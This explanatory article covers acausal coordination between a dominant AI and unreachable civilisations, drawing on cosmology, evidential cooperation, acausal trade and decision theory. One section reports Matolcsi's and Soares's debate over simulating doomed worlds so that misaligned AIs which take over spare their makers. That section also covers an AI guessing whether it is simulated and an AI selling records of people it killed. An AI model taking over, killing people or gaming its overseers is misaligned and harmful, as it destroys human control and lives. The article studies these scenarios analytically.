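# Acausal coordination between a dominant AI and distant civilisations

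## A dominant AI and the civilisations it can never meet

Acausal coordination means taking account, when choosing, of agents one cannot physically affect, because their choices are correlated with one's own or because they can predict one's own. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Cosmology makes it relevant, because most of what exists may lie beyond anyone's physical reach. Suppose a single AI pursuing human values gains lasting control of everything it can ever reach. It would have no rivals within reach to bargain with. Yet there may be civilisations it can never contact, some of what they do may matter according to human values, and some of them may choose the way the AI does. The question is whether this gives the AI, or the people who design it, any reason to act differently. No such AI exists and nobody has observed a distant civilisation,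 so work on this question consists mostly of argument and formal models.

### Control of one's own world

A dominant AI has what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one actor take complete control of the world. Bostrom used the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that far exceed human ability. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and domination can be harder than destruction because the winner may also have to withstand every later attack.

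An AI with such a lead could form a singleton, a world order with only one effective decision-maker at the top. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, wrote that a singleton can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy and can control the major features of its domain. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise left everyone alone. Bostrom also noted that many singletons could exist at once if they were too far apart for causal contact. A dominant AI, meaning a single AI with a decisive strategic advantage, may be supreme in its own domain and also be one of very many singletons.

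The AI will pursue human values only if its final goals (the things it wants for their own sake) match what people value. Being powerful does not ensure that they will. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a dominant AI should not be expected to have human values unless its designers succeed in instilling them.

The term "human values" is also ambiguous, because people may want different things for remote places than for their own surroundings. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, warned that a civilisation might give its AI the values people apply to their own surroundings. Oesterheld imagined billions of happy, law-abiding, art-making aliens who enslave or kill trillions of less intelligent creatures every year. Most people on Earth may not care about that civilisation. Some would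 consider only the intelligent aliens and approve, and others would also consider the victims. An AI built with the indifferent attitude would not care what happens beyond its own borders, yet its makers could still say, with some justification, that it pursues human values.

### How far its power extends

Light speed alone would put nothing permanently out of reach, since a patient AI could wait. Expansion changes this. The space between groups of galaxies stretches while a signal crosses it, and the stretching accelerates, so each billion years of travel takes the signal past fewer new galaxies than the last. Cosmologists measure this in comoving distance, which is how far apart things are on the scale of the present universe. The farthest that a signal sent at time t can ever get is

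R(t) = ∫ c dt′ / a(t′), taken from t to infinity,

where c is the speed of light and a(t′) is the scale of space at time t′ relative to today. If a ends up growing exponentially, the integral is finite.

*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts the distance that light from the Big Bang has covered at 46.4 billion light years, and the distance it could eventually cover at 62.9 billion. That leaves 16.5 billion light years for anything that sets out now. This distance is the radius of our reachable region, the part of the universe that an actor's physical effects can ever reach. The region holds about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those now observable. Telescopes still show us many galaxies that now lie beyond it, including most of those in the Hubble Deep Field (*Encyclopedia of Astrophysics*, 2025), but we will never see them as they are today.

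Even this is an upper limit, because spacecraft travelling at no more than a tenth of light speed could reach only about a thousandth of the matter, and a billion-year delay would put about a fifth of the galaxies out of reach. After roughly 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group would remain within reach.

Two civilisations must be farther apart than this to be completely separate, because two that cannot reach each other might still meet in between. Ord puts the threshold at 33 billion light years for two that both set out now. Beyond that distance, nothing either one does from now on can affect anything the other can affect. A civilisation that set out earlier can reach farther.

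The same geometry separates a dominant AI from parts of itself. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculated that if a civilisation expands at more than about 26% of light speed, signals from most of its final volume will never reach the home galaxy. A fast-spreading AI would therefore have outposts that must coordinate with home without ever being able to send a signal back, though they would start from a shared design.

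These limits assume ΛCDM, the standard cosmological model, in which the dark energy that drives the acceleration keeps a constant density. *ΛCDM* (2025), a paper on the model's prospects, reports some evidence against this assumption. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) collaboration measured the redshifts of more than 20 million galaxies, combined its results with other data, and found 3 to 4 sigma evidence that dark energy varies. In the formula fitted to the data, the acceleration does not last, and by Ord's analysis a universe that stops accelerating has no finite limit on reach. But the formula has known shortcomings for predicting the future, and the variation could be an artefact. In *On the potential for inhomogeneities to mimic an evolving dark energy*, Macpherson and Valogiannis (2026) simulated 20 observers in a lumpy universe whose dark energy is constant on average,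 and one of those observers inferred parameters consistent with DESI's.

Ord expects that if the limit did vanish, an expanding civilisation would eventually run into others on all sides. It would deal with those neighbours through ordinary diplomacy or war. Some civilisations would still be out of reach, because distance is only one of the barriers.

### Three things people call a multiverse

Oesterheld uses "multiverse" for any reality large enough to hold many civilisations beyond causal contact. At least three kinds of multiverse fit this definition, and the physicist Max Tegmark arranged them into a hierarchy in *Parallel Universes* (2003).

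The least exotic picture is a single universe that extends very far, perhaps for ever. Remote regions obey the same laws as ours and differ only in how their matter was first arranged. Another picture comes from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the possible outcomes of a quantum event all occur, each in its own branch, and a process called decoherence keeps the branches from interacting. Tegmark notes that branches add no new kinds of universe. But they could contain worlds much like ours, such as an Earth whose history split off a century ago and ended with a different AI in charge.

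Tegmark divides universes with different physical laws into two kinds. The first are bubbles left by cosmic inflation, a burst of very rapid early expansion, and may have different particles and constants. The second are separate mathematical structures with different fundamental equations, which Tegmark describes in *The Multiverse Hierarchy* (2009) as completely disconnected from our universe.

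Which picture is true matters because the AI has to guess which civilisations exist. Life on Earth is some guide to what evolves under the same physics and a better guide to life in a branch that shares most of our history, but a poor guide to life in a universe with different particles.

### Choosing alike without contact

Two sisters who think very much alike live in different cities and are not in touch. Each is deciding whether to spend Saturday visiting their ill father. Each would rather stay at home, but would be happier if both went than if neither did. The older sister's decision has no physical effect on the younger. But because she knows how alike they are, once she decides to go she should think her sister is more likely to go too. Her acausal influence is the difference between the probability she would give to her sister going after deciding to go herself and the probability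 she would give after deciding to stay. If these are 70% and 30%, her acausal influence is 40 percentage points. The main decision theories disagree about whether she should count this as a reason to go.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought that people in such positions should treat their own choice as evidence about what the others will choose, and in 1983 he named this reasoning superrationality. In Oesterheld's simplified version of Hofstadter's test case, 20 players each choose, without talking, between adding $2 to everyone else's payoff and adding $5 to their own. Each player gets $38 if all give and $5 if all take, but whatever the others do, a player is $5 better off taking. Let Δ be the amount by which a player's own giving raises the probability that each other player gives. Giving then has the higher expected payoff when 2 × 19 × Δ exceeds 5, which means Δ must be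 more than about 13 percentage points.

Hofstadter ran a game of this kind with friends and colleagues. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, but some of the six cooperated for reasons unrelated to similarity. One flipped a coin, and another did not want to go on record as a defector. Later experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game with the same structure, are more suggestive. Participants defected 97% of the time when they knew the other player had defected and 84% when they knew the other had cooperated, but only 63% when they did not know. This pattern is consistent with people treating their own choice as evidence about the other player's, though the usual explanation is irrationality. Oesterheld also doubts that people have strong acausal intuitions in daily life.

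### Similarity and prediction

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) applies the sisters' reasoning to the multiverse. It relies on similarity of reasoning and needs no detailed model of any particular partner. Oesterheld imagines an agent that cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering is left. It can do 1 more unit of good for its own cause, or 100 units for agents elsewhere who value art, science and happy lives. If it chooses the 100, it has reason to expect that art-lovers in worlds full of suffering will likewise choose to reduce suffering there. The agent may help some who could never help it and receive help from others it could never help.

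In acausal trade, each party models the other, perhaps by knowing its source code, and makes its action conditional on what it predicts the other will do. The parties need not be alike. Prediction is difficult because it is circular, with the first agent having to predict the second while the second predicts the first. Oesterheld cites a 2014 result by Barasz and colleagues that programs with access to each other's code can sometimes resolve this circularity and cooperate.

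Writers disagree about where to draw the line between the two. Oesterheld regards superrationality as arguably a special case of acausal trade in which similarity provides the correlation and the agents don't need to model each other. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds: Potential Objections* (2024), a list of questions and answers about ECL, treats the two as typically different mechanisms. A commenter there objected that an ECL reasoner must check that the correlation survives its own reasoning about the correlation, and that this check would closely resemble the mutual prediction in acausal trade.

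A reply in the same thread conceded the confusion but offered some practical differences. A trader usually wants to verify what the partner does and gains from learning about it, while someone doing ECL has no need to verify and may even lose by learning too much. The reply also suggested that commitment races, in which each party gains by binding itself to a demand before the others do, make little sense under ECL alone. Threats seem to make little sense there too, because there is little point in threatening an agent unless one expects the threat to change what it does, and that takes a prediction.

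### Where the ideas came from

Decision theorists discussed correlated choice before Hofstadter named it, but for decades hardly anyone connected it with cosmology. Oesterheld credits Gary Drescher's 2006 book *Good and Real* with the most thorough earlier treatment. Drescher also discussed many-worlds quantum mechanics in the book but did not link the two. Oesterheld's 2017 paper made the link, under the name multiverse-wide superrationality. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between powerful AIs, lists the work since then in its *Overview* of the subject under the newer name, ECL. It says ECL is not currently one of its priorities.

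Work on making conflict less harmful began separately. In unpublished work in 2016, Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals, which are goals added to an agent and meant to draw threats away from what it really values. Tobias Baumann named and published the idea in 2017, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) then formally treated a more general class of approaches.

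Experiments can settle only part of this. As Oesterheld explains, if someone cooperates with an exact copy and does well, a sceptic can reply that the copy would have cooperated anyway, and nobody can observe what would have happened if that person had chosen differently. Tests on language models can show how today's systems reason about such problems, but not which reasoning is correct.

### The argument in steps

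The case that a dominant AI should care about all this runs as follows.

1. Other civilisations exist outside the AI's reachable region.
2. Human values, as the AI pursues them, give weight to what happens there.
3. Some of those civilisations make choices that are correlated with the AI's, or can predict what it will choose.
4. The AI therefore stands to gain from coordinating with them, or to suffer from their threats.
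5. Bargaining between such parties can fail, leaving all of them worse off than some available agreement would have.
6. Safeguards against bargaining failure therefore matter even to an AI that has no rivals within reach.

Whether other civilisations exist is a question for physics and biology, but the claim about values is a moral one. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1* points out that most versions of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their outcomes, give no weight to distance as such. Someone whose ethics centres on nearby people or particular relationships could reject the argument at this step.

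Correlation between agents is probably the weakest part of the case for acausal coordination. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that agents may be much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who do not. Cooperating with the first group gains little, since its members already want the same things. DiGiovanni thinks this doubt probably extends to advanced superintelligences. However, the doubt concerns coordination based on similarity, and an AI that others can predict in detail might still face offers and threats.

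In *Acausal safety: fund a team to do research and interventions*, a funding appeal on Manifund, Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Chi Nguyen wrote that an aligned AI could lose all of humanity's resources by handling acausal interactions badly, or multiply the value humanity creates by handling them well. They gave no calculation for either claim.

Bargaining failure at least has a clear mechanism. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Each can verify the other's commitment only after a delay, so both may lock in incompatible demands before either finds out. A safe Pareto improvement would change how the two bargain so that neither ends up worse off, whatever their original strategies were. Civilisations that never meet cannot inspect each other's commitments, as DiGiovanni's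 AIs eventually can, so a safeguard that depends on inspection may not help them.

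## Working out whether the AI has anything to gain

Whether a dominant AI needs to coordinate with distant civilisations depends on what it wants to achieve. It needs nothing from civilisations it can never contact to keep control of its own region. They cannot send a ship or a signal there, so they can neither seize the region nor help to defend it.

The AI may need the cooperation of distant civilisations to do as well as possible by human values. If people care about what happens everywhere, the AI's own region, even if perfectly arranged, is only a small part of what they care about, and others control the rest. The AI may also need this cooperation to avoid harm done elsewhere. A distant civilisation might farm animals cruelly or build an AI that kills everyone, and human values may count that as a loss even though no human will ever see it. Threats meant to influence the AI would be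 another kind of harm.

### Whether human values qualify

Oesterheld lists five conditions that must hold before an agent can gain from superrational cooperation. The first is that the agent must care about the state of the world, not only about its own conduct or state of mind. The benefits of cooperation occur elsewhere, so a person whose ethics only forbade certain acts would gain nothing from it. Few people have such an ethics. In a 2014 survey of philosophers that Oesterheld cites, 23.6% called themselves consequentialists, while 44.1% chose deontology, which judges acts by rules, or virtue ethics, which looks to character. Yet 68.2% would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed fewer people, and only 7.6% would not. People who live by rules often want others to follow them too. Someone who would never kill usually also wants there to be fewer murders, and a distant civilisation can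 satisfy that wish. Human values therefore probably meet this condition, but an AI whose designers gave it only rules about its own behaviour might not.

Concern for distant places is more doubtful. Most people in rich countries would save a child drowning in a nearby pond but give fairly little to charity, and they usually prefer local causes even though money does more good in poor countries. Oesterheld infers that most people are somewhat altruistic but care more about what is near.

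Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* sets a demanding standard for having universe-wide values. Someone meets it if effects beyond their reach would outweigh everything else in their decisions, supposing their choices could have large enough effects there. Probably few people have only such values, but Finnveden thinks it more realistic to see most people as having several sets of values at once. The argument then applies to whichever part of them is universe-wide. That part would have its own reason to cooperate and would have to bargain with the rest for resources. An AI with similarly mixed values might use most of its region for local aims and the remainder with distant civilisations in mind.

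If human values are purely local, the case for coordination fails because nothing a distant civilisation did would count as a gain or a loss. The AI would waste resources by doing such civilisations favours, however many existed, however similarly they reasoned and whichever decision theory was correct. However, this requires people to be indifferent to distant places after thinking about them. It is not enough that most people have never considered the matter.

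Cooperation also requires each party to know something about what the others want. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, so that leaving out one small part can ruin the result. A mind with every human value except the dislike of boredom might replay a single excellent experience forever. If he is right, a civilisation that tried to please us by roughly guessing our values might produce almost nothing we wanted.

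Oesterheld agrees that human values are fragile but thinks Yudkowsky overstates how fragile. Oesterheld considers endless repetitive happiness much better than a world full of suffering, but admits that a personal priority on preventing suffering may influence this judgement. A helper also doesn't need to please any particular species. No one knows whether the values of evolved species lie close together or form small clusters with nothing in between. If they lie close together, a helper that slightly misjudges one civilisation's values will still benefit a slightly different civilisation, but if they are clustered, it will benefit nobody.

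Some human values are probably easier to guess than others. Finnveden suggests that many more civilisations may share our concern about suffering than share our idea of a good future. If ten times as many do, but their choices are on average only half as strongly correlated with ours, the value of work on reducing suffering would rise fivefold relative to work on that good future.

A civilisation's values may be impossible to serve even when they are known. Oesterheld imagines the Namuhs, who reason about cooperation much as we might but care only about other Namuhs, and whose bodies could not exist under our physical laws. We could do nothing for them. We could do little more for a civilisation of brilliant mathematicians who value only new theorems, because they would probably find any theorem of ours first. Most human values are easier to serve. Any civilisation can treat the animals on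 its own planet well, and many people would count that as good. The AI would have billions of galaxies to use in returning favours.

Finally, there must be something to gain from the exchange. Oesterheld describes a queen who wants only paperclips and a king who wants only staples. They live in separate universes, and each has a hundred tons of steel. If one of them used some steel to make what the other wants, the first would lose as much as the other gained, so neither has a reason to cooperate. If each also became more efficient with practice, both would be worse off dividing their steel between the two products than making only their own. Human values have more parts, and many of them are compatible. For instance, a society can be both happy and virtuous.

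### Whether anyone is out there

Nobody has found life beyond Earth. The case for many civilisations therefore rests mainly on how much exists beyond what we can see.

Oesterheld quotes Tegmark's 2003 statement that a spatially infinite universe is the simplest and most popular cosmological model. In such a universe, with the same laws everywhere and varied starting conditions, whatever happened here by ordinary chance should happen again infinitely many times, however rare life may be. Measurements show that space is very nearly flat, but they cannot establish that it is infinite. Perfectly flat space of the simplest shape would be infinite, while a slight curvature of the right kind would make it finite, perhaps only a few hundred times as large as the part we can observe. In a finite universe of that size, whether the AI has anything to gain would depend on how often life arises, and we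 can infer little about that from one example.

Other ideas in physics also suggest that many civilisations exist. If the many-worlds interpretation is correct, there are other branches of Earth's history, and civilisations exist in them even if life never arose on another planet. Oesterheld cites tentative polls in which between 10% and 50% of physicists accepted this interpretation. Eternal inflation would produce many bubble universes. In a cyclic universe, which repeatedly expands and collapses, different cycles could contain civilisations that never meet. Only one of these ideas has to be right, so it seems more likely than not that many civilisations exist. But they all extend theories tested here to places nobody can check.

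Oesterheld adds a practical reason to act as though the universe is large. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no other civilisation exists. If none exists, the AI loses a little by doing favours that benefit nobody. If very many exist, its choice may be correlated with the choices of a great number of others, so most of what is at stake lies in the large universe. This argument doesn't work for all values. Someone who wants to raise average welfare may have far more influence in a small universe, and should perhaps act as though the universe is small.

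The argument can also fail if the multiverse is too large. If every possible world exists, as some philosophers hold, then everything possible happens somewhere whatever anyone does, and no action seems better than any other.

### Where the gains come from

Cooperation is worthwhile when one party can give up little to provide something another values highly. The clearest reason to expect such opportunities is diminishing returns, which explain why the suffering-reducer in Oesterheld's example can gain only 1 by its own values but give 100 to others. Suppose its counterpart is an art-lover whose world already has most of the interesting things it could contain, and who can likewise gain 1 or give 100.

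If the AI and a single counterpart both keep to their own causes, each gains 1. If both give, each gains 100. Giving raises the AI's expected gain if it makes the counterpart more than one percentage point more likely to give.

There will be other agents with the same values in the same position, though, and they will tend to make the same choice. Whenever one of them gives, the cause of reducing suffering loses another unit. Suppose there are m such agents and n counterparts. Let q be the amount by which the agent's giving raises the probability that each of the m gives, and let p be the corresponding amount for each of the n. Giving then pays when

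100 × n × p > 1 + m × q.

If the two groups are the same size, each has very many members, and p equals q, the agent gains about a hundred times what it gives up, by its own values. If p is a fiftieth of q, it still gains about twice what it gives up. If p is less than a hundredth of q, it loses more than it gains. Estimating p and q is a separate and harder problem. The figure of 100 is also an assumption, and it presupposes that one can compare units of good between agents who want different things, which Oesterheld acknowledges is difficult.

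How far this applies to a dominant AI depends on which human values it pursues. It would need only a tiny part of its region to preserve every living species and every language, and could be generous with the rest. But if it wanted as many flourishing lives as possible, it could use every galaxy, and would value each additional one as much as the first.

In that second case, the gains from doing favours are much smaller, according to *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Suppose one person values pleasure and another values freedom, and each controls a galaxy and has unlimited use for more resources. The first could allow more freedom while giving up little pleasure, and the second could do the reverse. But even if both galaxies ended up almost ideal for both people, each person would get only about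 twice what they had before. A hundredfold gain would require something nearly ideal by a hundred different value systems at once, which probably doesn't exist.

Differences in skill or circumstance could add to the gains from coordination. If several civilisations all value knowledge, fun and technology, each might concentrate on the one it is best placed to produce. But an agent usually knows its own values better than anyone else's, which gives it an advantage in serving its own.

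### Goods that many civilisations value

Larger gains are possible if civilisations share some aims. Forethought uses the term "moral public good" for something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whether or not they benefit personally. Its example is a society of a million people, each deciding whether to fill a distant galaxy with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good, and cares nothing for anyone else's simulations. Acting alone, they all choose the simulations. If they agree to produce the shared good instead, each gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, and so ends up a thousand times better off.

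Forethought then asks what happens when one person holds all the power. In its model, a person's utility is

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g,

where x is spending on that person's basic needs, y is spending on their simulations and g is everyone's total spending on the shared good. The total budget is $100 trillion.

| Who decides | Basic needs | Simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Everything else | $0 |
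| 10 billion people, each acting alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

The ruler spends nothing on the shared good because a dollar of simulations is worth five billion times as much to them as a dollar spent on the shared good. Ten billion people acting together do better because each dollar one of them gives up brings ten billion dollars of spending on the shared good.

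A dominant AI is in the ruler's position, since it has nobody nearby to make such an agreement with. Forethought argues that ECL could take the place of the missing citizens. If the AI spends on something that many civilisations value, it has evidence that correlated agents elsewhere do so too, and it values what they produce. If it spends on something only it values, it has evidence that those agents spend on their own peculiar aims, which is mostly worthless to it. The AI's potential gain therefore depends on the number of correlated agents that share its widely held aims, divided by the number that share its peculiar ones. For the ruler in the model, this ratio would have to exceed five billion. Free-riding would bring no advantage, because an agent that held back would have evidence that the others were holding back too.

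Forethought mentions ratios above 10³⁰ as a possibility, but its authors disagree about how large the ratio is. If agents that reason alike also tend to want the same things, most of the AI's correlated partners will share its peculiar aims, and the ratio will be much smaller.

The argument also fails if all civilisations want exactly the same things, since they would then produce those things anyway, or if they have no aims in common. It also fails for an agent that always spends a fixed share of its resources on shared aims, regardless of how much good that spending does. People today give to charity in roughly this way, and the argument would not apply to an AI that copied them.

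Human values seem to include both kinds of aim. People want human cultures to continue, and they also want less suffering, more knowledge and more happy lives wherever these are possible. Forethought's argument would move the AI towards the second kind. This is good only if the aims that civilisations share are good, and many civilisations might agree, for instance, on punishing wrongdoers excessively.

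### Paying distant AIs to spare their makers

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) proposes that civilisations that succeed in controlling their own AI should insure those that fail. A successful civilisation would use a small part of its resources to run many convincing simulations of societies about to build powerful AI. In some of these, a misaligned AI (one with goals its makers did not intend) would take over.

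The people running the simulation would then watch what it did. To earn the reward, the AI must leave its makers alive and free, and alter its own code so that it can never harm them. It must do this before it can find out whether its world is real. If it complies, it receives ten planets in the real universe, whereas otherwise it can expect at most a server to run on.

A misaligned AI that takes over a real world faces the same choice without knowing whether its world is real. If it spares its makers, it loses one planet if the world is real and gains ten if it is simulated. An AI that values every planet equally should therefore spare them whenever it thinks the chance of being in such a simulation is greater than 1 in 11. Matolcsi regards this as another way of describing acausal trade. The simulations are partly meant to persuade AIs that would not take acausal trade seriously.

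The dominant AI would give up ten planets for each simulated AI that complied, so that people it will never meet could keep one. Matolcsi concedes that this is a bad deal for total utilitarians, who want to maximise total welfare. The deal appeals instead to the ordinary wish that people and their children should not be killed. Finnveden similarly notes that ECL would lead a misaligned AI to spare its makers only if distant agents care more about that than about what else the same resources could achieve.

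The misaligned AI may lose more than a planet, because working around living people could delay its expansion into space. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose it at most one hundred-millionth of the resources it could reach, and thinks enough people would be willing to give up that much.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of extinction from misaligned AI, disputed the proposal in comments on Matolcsi's post, arguing among other things that there may be too few survivors to offer the AI enough in exchange. The outcome may already be nearly certain without our knowing what it is, so a 20% chance that humanity succeeds does not mean that it succeeds in 20% of quantum branches. If success would take 75 lucky coin tosses, humanity survives in about one branch in 4 × 10²², and the survivors could hardly obtain one star for the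 branches where humanity failed, even by offering everything they had.

Matolcsi replied that branches that split from ours long ago count too, provided the people in them would think of the same deal. Quantum chance affects who is born, so decades of it should be able to change the outcome. Soares agreed that 75 coin tosses would very probably be enough if they started fifty years earlier, but guessed that it would take more if they started in 2024, in a world that was going to fail.

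Counting older branches creates another problem, because survivors whose history split from ours long ago have an enormous number of lost civilisations to save and cannot easily tell which ever existed. Soares compared this to a gas that was once squeezed into the corner of a box and has since spread out. It is easy to describe an arrangement of particles that looks right, but hardly any such arrangement would return to the corner if time ran backwards. Similarly, survivors who guessed at lost civilisations would use nearly all their resources on ones that never existed. Each additional bit of uncertainty halves what reaches a real one. If one branch in a billion survives and 50 bits of uncertainty remain, the survivors cannot give a real civilisation even one star.

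Soares withdrew this objection after the two began to draft the terms of a bet. Survivors could avoid much of the guessing by watching for living species in their own region and using any that was about to build a misaligned AI. Even where they had to guess, a misaligned AI that could not tell real worlds from simulated ones should accept the deal, because misaligned AIs as a whole would end up controlling more. Another commenter thought Soares had conceded too much, arguing that most of the histories survivors might simulate never happen anywhere, so an AI in a history that physics really produces would have reason to think it is not in a simulation. Whether Soares was right to concede therefore depends on how well an AI could tell from the inside whether it is in a simulation.

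Soares did not withdraw the other objections. One is that survivors would have rivals, since an AI in another doomed world might offer two planets of paperclips in return for one of staples. Matolcsi expects rivals to find it hard to outbid humans, because some humans would give far more than one planet in return for Earth. Soares also thinks the scheme amounts to a simpler transaction, in which a misaligned AI keeps records of the people it kills and sells those records to aliens it meets in space. The aliens might revive those people out of kindness or for purposes the people would hate. Soares now accepts that a meaningful share of buyers could be keeping to a bargain like Matolcsi's, but still expects the results to be strange more often than nice.

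It is also unclear whether survivors would keep their promises once they were safe. One commenter compared a promise made today to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books. Matolcsi thought an adult might well keep that vow if it cost only a hundred-millionth of the fortune. For a dominant AI, the answer depends on whether the values it pursues include rescuing strangers at a rate of ten planets for one.

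### When there is no need

A dominant AI has no need to coordinate with distant civilisations, in any of the three senses, if at least one of these is true:

- The values it pursues are purely local, or concern only its own conduct.
- No civilisations exist beyond its reach.
- It has nothing to offer them, or they have nothing to offer it, or every favour costs as much as it is worth.
- All the civilisations whose choices go with its own already want exactly what it wants. Oesterheld makes an exception for cases where agents with the same goal still have to divide the work.
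- No distant agent's choice is correlated with the AI's or depends on a prediction of it.

The AI would have to be fairly sure of one of these before ignoring the matter, because a small chance of a large gain can justify a favour that takes few resources.

Even a dominant AI with purely local values would have to consider what its simulators wanted if it were in a simulation, because they could affect its region. Matolcsi points out that if a misaligned AI has reason to suspect that it is in a simulation, so do we.

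## Choosing a decision theory under which coordination makes sense

Even if a dominant AI cares about distant places, and civilisations there could do things it values, it needs a reason to think that its choice bears on theirs. Whether it has one depends on its decision theory, because decision theories differ about what an agent should treat as fixed when it compares its options.

Hofstadter's game for 20 players, which Oesterheld calls the donation game, illustrates the differences. Cooperating adds $2 to every other player's payoff and defecting adds $5 to one's own, so each player gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect. A lone defector gets the most, $43, while a lone cooperator gets nothing.

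### Four decision theories

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) treats causal decision theory (CDT), evidential decision theory (EDT) and its own functional decision theory (FDT) as variations on one formula. In all three theories, the agent maximises the expected value of V, the worth of the outcome, but they differ in how the agent should imagine each option. Updateless decision theory (UDT) fits the same pattern. In the table, x is what the agent has observed and a is a possible act.

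| Theory | What the agent chooses | What it maximises |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | An act a | E(V), given x and do(a) |
| EDT | An act a | E(V), given x and a |
| UDT | A policy π | E(V), given π |
| FDT | The output a of its decision function F for input x | E(V), given do(F(x) = a) |

The expression do(a), from Judea Pearl's work on causation, means setting the act to a and then updating only what the act causes, so a CDT agent compares physical consequences. An EDT agent imagines learning that it has performed the act and updates its beliefs about everything, including what distant agents are doing.

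A UDT agent chooses a policy, a rule that assigns an act to every observation it might make. It judges policies by the beliefs it had before observing anything, so x does not appear in the formula. UDT has several versions, and the table gives the one closest to EDT.

FDT is related to UDT. An FDT agent sees itself as computing a mathematical function F from observations to choices. It considers what would be different if F had a different output, including the choice of any other agent that computes F. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that selects whole policies, as UDT does.

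Suppose one player in the donation game, Mira, thinks that each of the others is 60% likely to cooperate if she does and 40% likely if she defects. Under EDT, cooperating is worth 38 × 0.6 = $22.80 and defecting is worth 38 × 0.4 + 5 = $20.20, so she cooperates. If p is the chance that each other player cooperates given that Mira does, and q the chance given that she defects, she does better by cooperating when 38p exceeds 38q + 5. Her acausal influence, p − q, must therefore be more than 5/38, the threshold of about 13 percentage points given earlier. This threshold falls as the number of players rises. With 2,001 players it would be 5/4,000, or an eighth of a percentage point, so very weak correlations might matter in a large universe, though this doesn't show how strong the correlations actually are.

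Under CDT, Mira treats the other players' choices as unaffected by her own. If she expects a fraction r of them to cooperate, she gets 38r by cooperating and 38r + 5 by defecting. Defecting is $5 better whatever r is, even if the others are exact copies of her.

Under FDT, it matters why the choices are correlated. If k of the other 19 players compute the same function as Mira, a change in that function's output changes k other choices, each worth $2 to her, so she cooperates if k is at least 3. If the correlation has nothing to do with how she reasons, she defects. UDT gives the same answer as EDT here, because nobody learns anything before choosing.

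An evidential reasoner can't expect to get the $43 by adopting the rule that everyone cooperates except her. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who tries this. Dennis's reasoning is evidence that the other players are each making an exception for themselves, but not that they are making one for him. A dominant AI that looked for reasons to exempt itself from a cooperative policy should likewise expect similar AIs elsewhere to find reasons to exempt themselves.

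Functional decision theory (FDT) can apply to civilisations that never meet. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that two working calculators on opposite sides of the universe will give the same answer to the same sum, and that two species might independently arrive at the same decision theory. But asking what would happen if a decision function had a different output means supposing that a mathematical fact is false, and nobody has a satisfactory method for working out what else would then change. FDT's equation needs a map of these dependencies as an input, and Yudkowsky and Soares call constructing this map perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. An AI that followed FDT would need at least a rough solution before it could tell which distant civilisations' choices were linked to its own.

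### The case for defecting

Philosophers usually argue about CDT using Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a clear box holds $1,000 and a closed box holds either $1 million or nothing. Before the agent chooses, a predictor who is right 99% of the time puts the million in the closed box only if she predicts that the agent will leave the clear box behind. Under EDT, taking only the closed box ("one-boxing") has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both ("two-boxing") has an expected value of $11,000. Under CDT, two-boxing is always worth $1,000 more, because the choice cannot change what is in the boxes. Nozick thought each choice had a seemingly valid argument for it, as *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) recounts.

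The best argument for CDT is probably that a well-informed friend would agree with it. A friend who could see inside the closed box would advise taking both boxes, whatever was in it. A friend who had read the other 19 replies in the donation game would advise Mira to defect, whatever they were. Mira knows in advance what this friend would tell her, so it seems strange for her to do the opposite.

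One-boxers answer that they end up rich. The philosopher J. M. Joyce and other defenders of CDT reply that the predictor rewards irrational people. A predictor could also pay people for choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and this would not make choosing alphabetically rational.

Defenders of CDT also argue that treating correlations as reasons to act leads to absurd choices. In the smoking lesion thought experiment, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer. A naive evidential reasoner gives up smoking because smoking would be a sign of the lesion, even though quitting does nothing to prevent cancer.

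Oesterheld replies to a similar case, in which a gene makes people chew gum and also gives them throat abscesses. The gene presumably works by making people want gum. Someone who decides against gum after reading the study and applying EDT has learned little about their genes, just as wet grass is little evidence of rain to someone who knows the sprinkler was on. Oesterheld adds that the correlation between similar reasoners is different, because it comes from what their reasoning has in common and not from a gene that influences each of them.

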